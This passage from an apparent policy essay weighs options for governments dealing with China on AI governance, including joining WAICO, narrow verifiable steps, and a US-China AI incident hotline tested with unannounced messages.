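| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi urged human control of AI in general | No explanation of how it would work |
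| "Minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned by Bessent | Not mentioned | No published text |

So far, engagement has required little sacrifice from the United States and has produced little. Washington tightened its chip controls while the talks continued, and no public evidence suggests that it gave China sensitive technology. But the military understanding is the kind of promise that a prestige-seeking government, American or Chinese, would make and then break, because other countries can hardly check whether a person or a machine chose a target.

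The year's events also count against blaming China's motives for the lack of agreement. In Shenzhen, it was Trump who ruled out global rules. A China that cared about safety would have made no more progress with him on them than one that wanted only prestige.

China has kept other diplomatic channels open. In September, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter asked whether the new dialogue, which looked closer to the American approach, marked a change in China's position. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that he also said China was willing to keep talking to Washington. Other governments can likewise talk to China in one forum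 and decline to join it in another.

### Three policies

Governments broadly have three choices. They can join WAICO and try to shape it, limit themselves to narrow steps that each side can check, or stay out of both. The best choice depends partly on what China mainly wants:

| China's main aim | Join and shape | Narrow, checkable steps | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Best, because China would welcome stricter safety work | Useful, but slower than necessary | Wastes a willing partner |
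| Influence | Gives China prestige cheaply, unless members bargain first | Best, because China would lose prestige by cheating | Leaves the rules to others |
| Protecting its industry | Mostly opens markets to Chinese companies | Best, if the steps avoid chips and trade secrets | Loses some protection against accidents |
| Separate agency aims | Could give WAICO a clearer purpose | Best, with the agency responsible for the subject | Leaves useful contacts unused |

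None of the four motives makes staying out the best policy. Staying out would be best if China mainly wanted rivals' technology or endorsements of censorship, because other countries could then gain only by refusing. A government that suspects that WAICO serves those aims can stay out of it and still answer a call about an escaped AI model.

A small state that needs training and has no AI laboratories risks little by joining WAICO and may get something valuable. A G7 government would lend China much more prestige by joining, so it should ask for more in return, such as published safety tests of the Chinese models that WAICO distributes. If China refused, the government could decline to join without losing anything.

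Narrow steps suit a government that is unsure what China wants, because they do reasonably well in every row and at worst waste some meetings. Even sceptics allow for them. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, forecasts that future engagement with China will concentrate on managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks.

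The serious objection is that the promises easiest to check may not be the ones that matter most. Officials could spend years comparing tests of public models while the most dangerous systems stayed inside laboratories closed to foreigners. Narrow steps are worth taking only if they are valuable in themselves or make harder steps possible.

A working incident channel would be valuable in itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments could start with unannounced test messages. Without inspecting anything, each would learn how quickly the other replied and whether the person replying understood the message. The tests wouldn't show whether either side would report an accident it could hide, but if messages repeatedly went unanswered, both would know not to rely on the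 channel.

The channel will also have to survive disputes about other subjects. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts had warned the new chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal could strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least announce who will answer messages sent through the channel.
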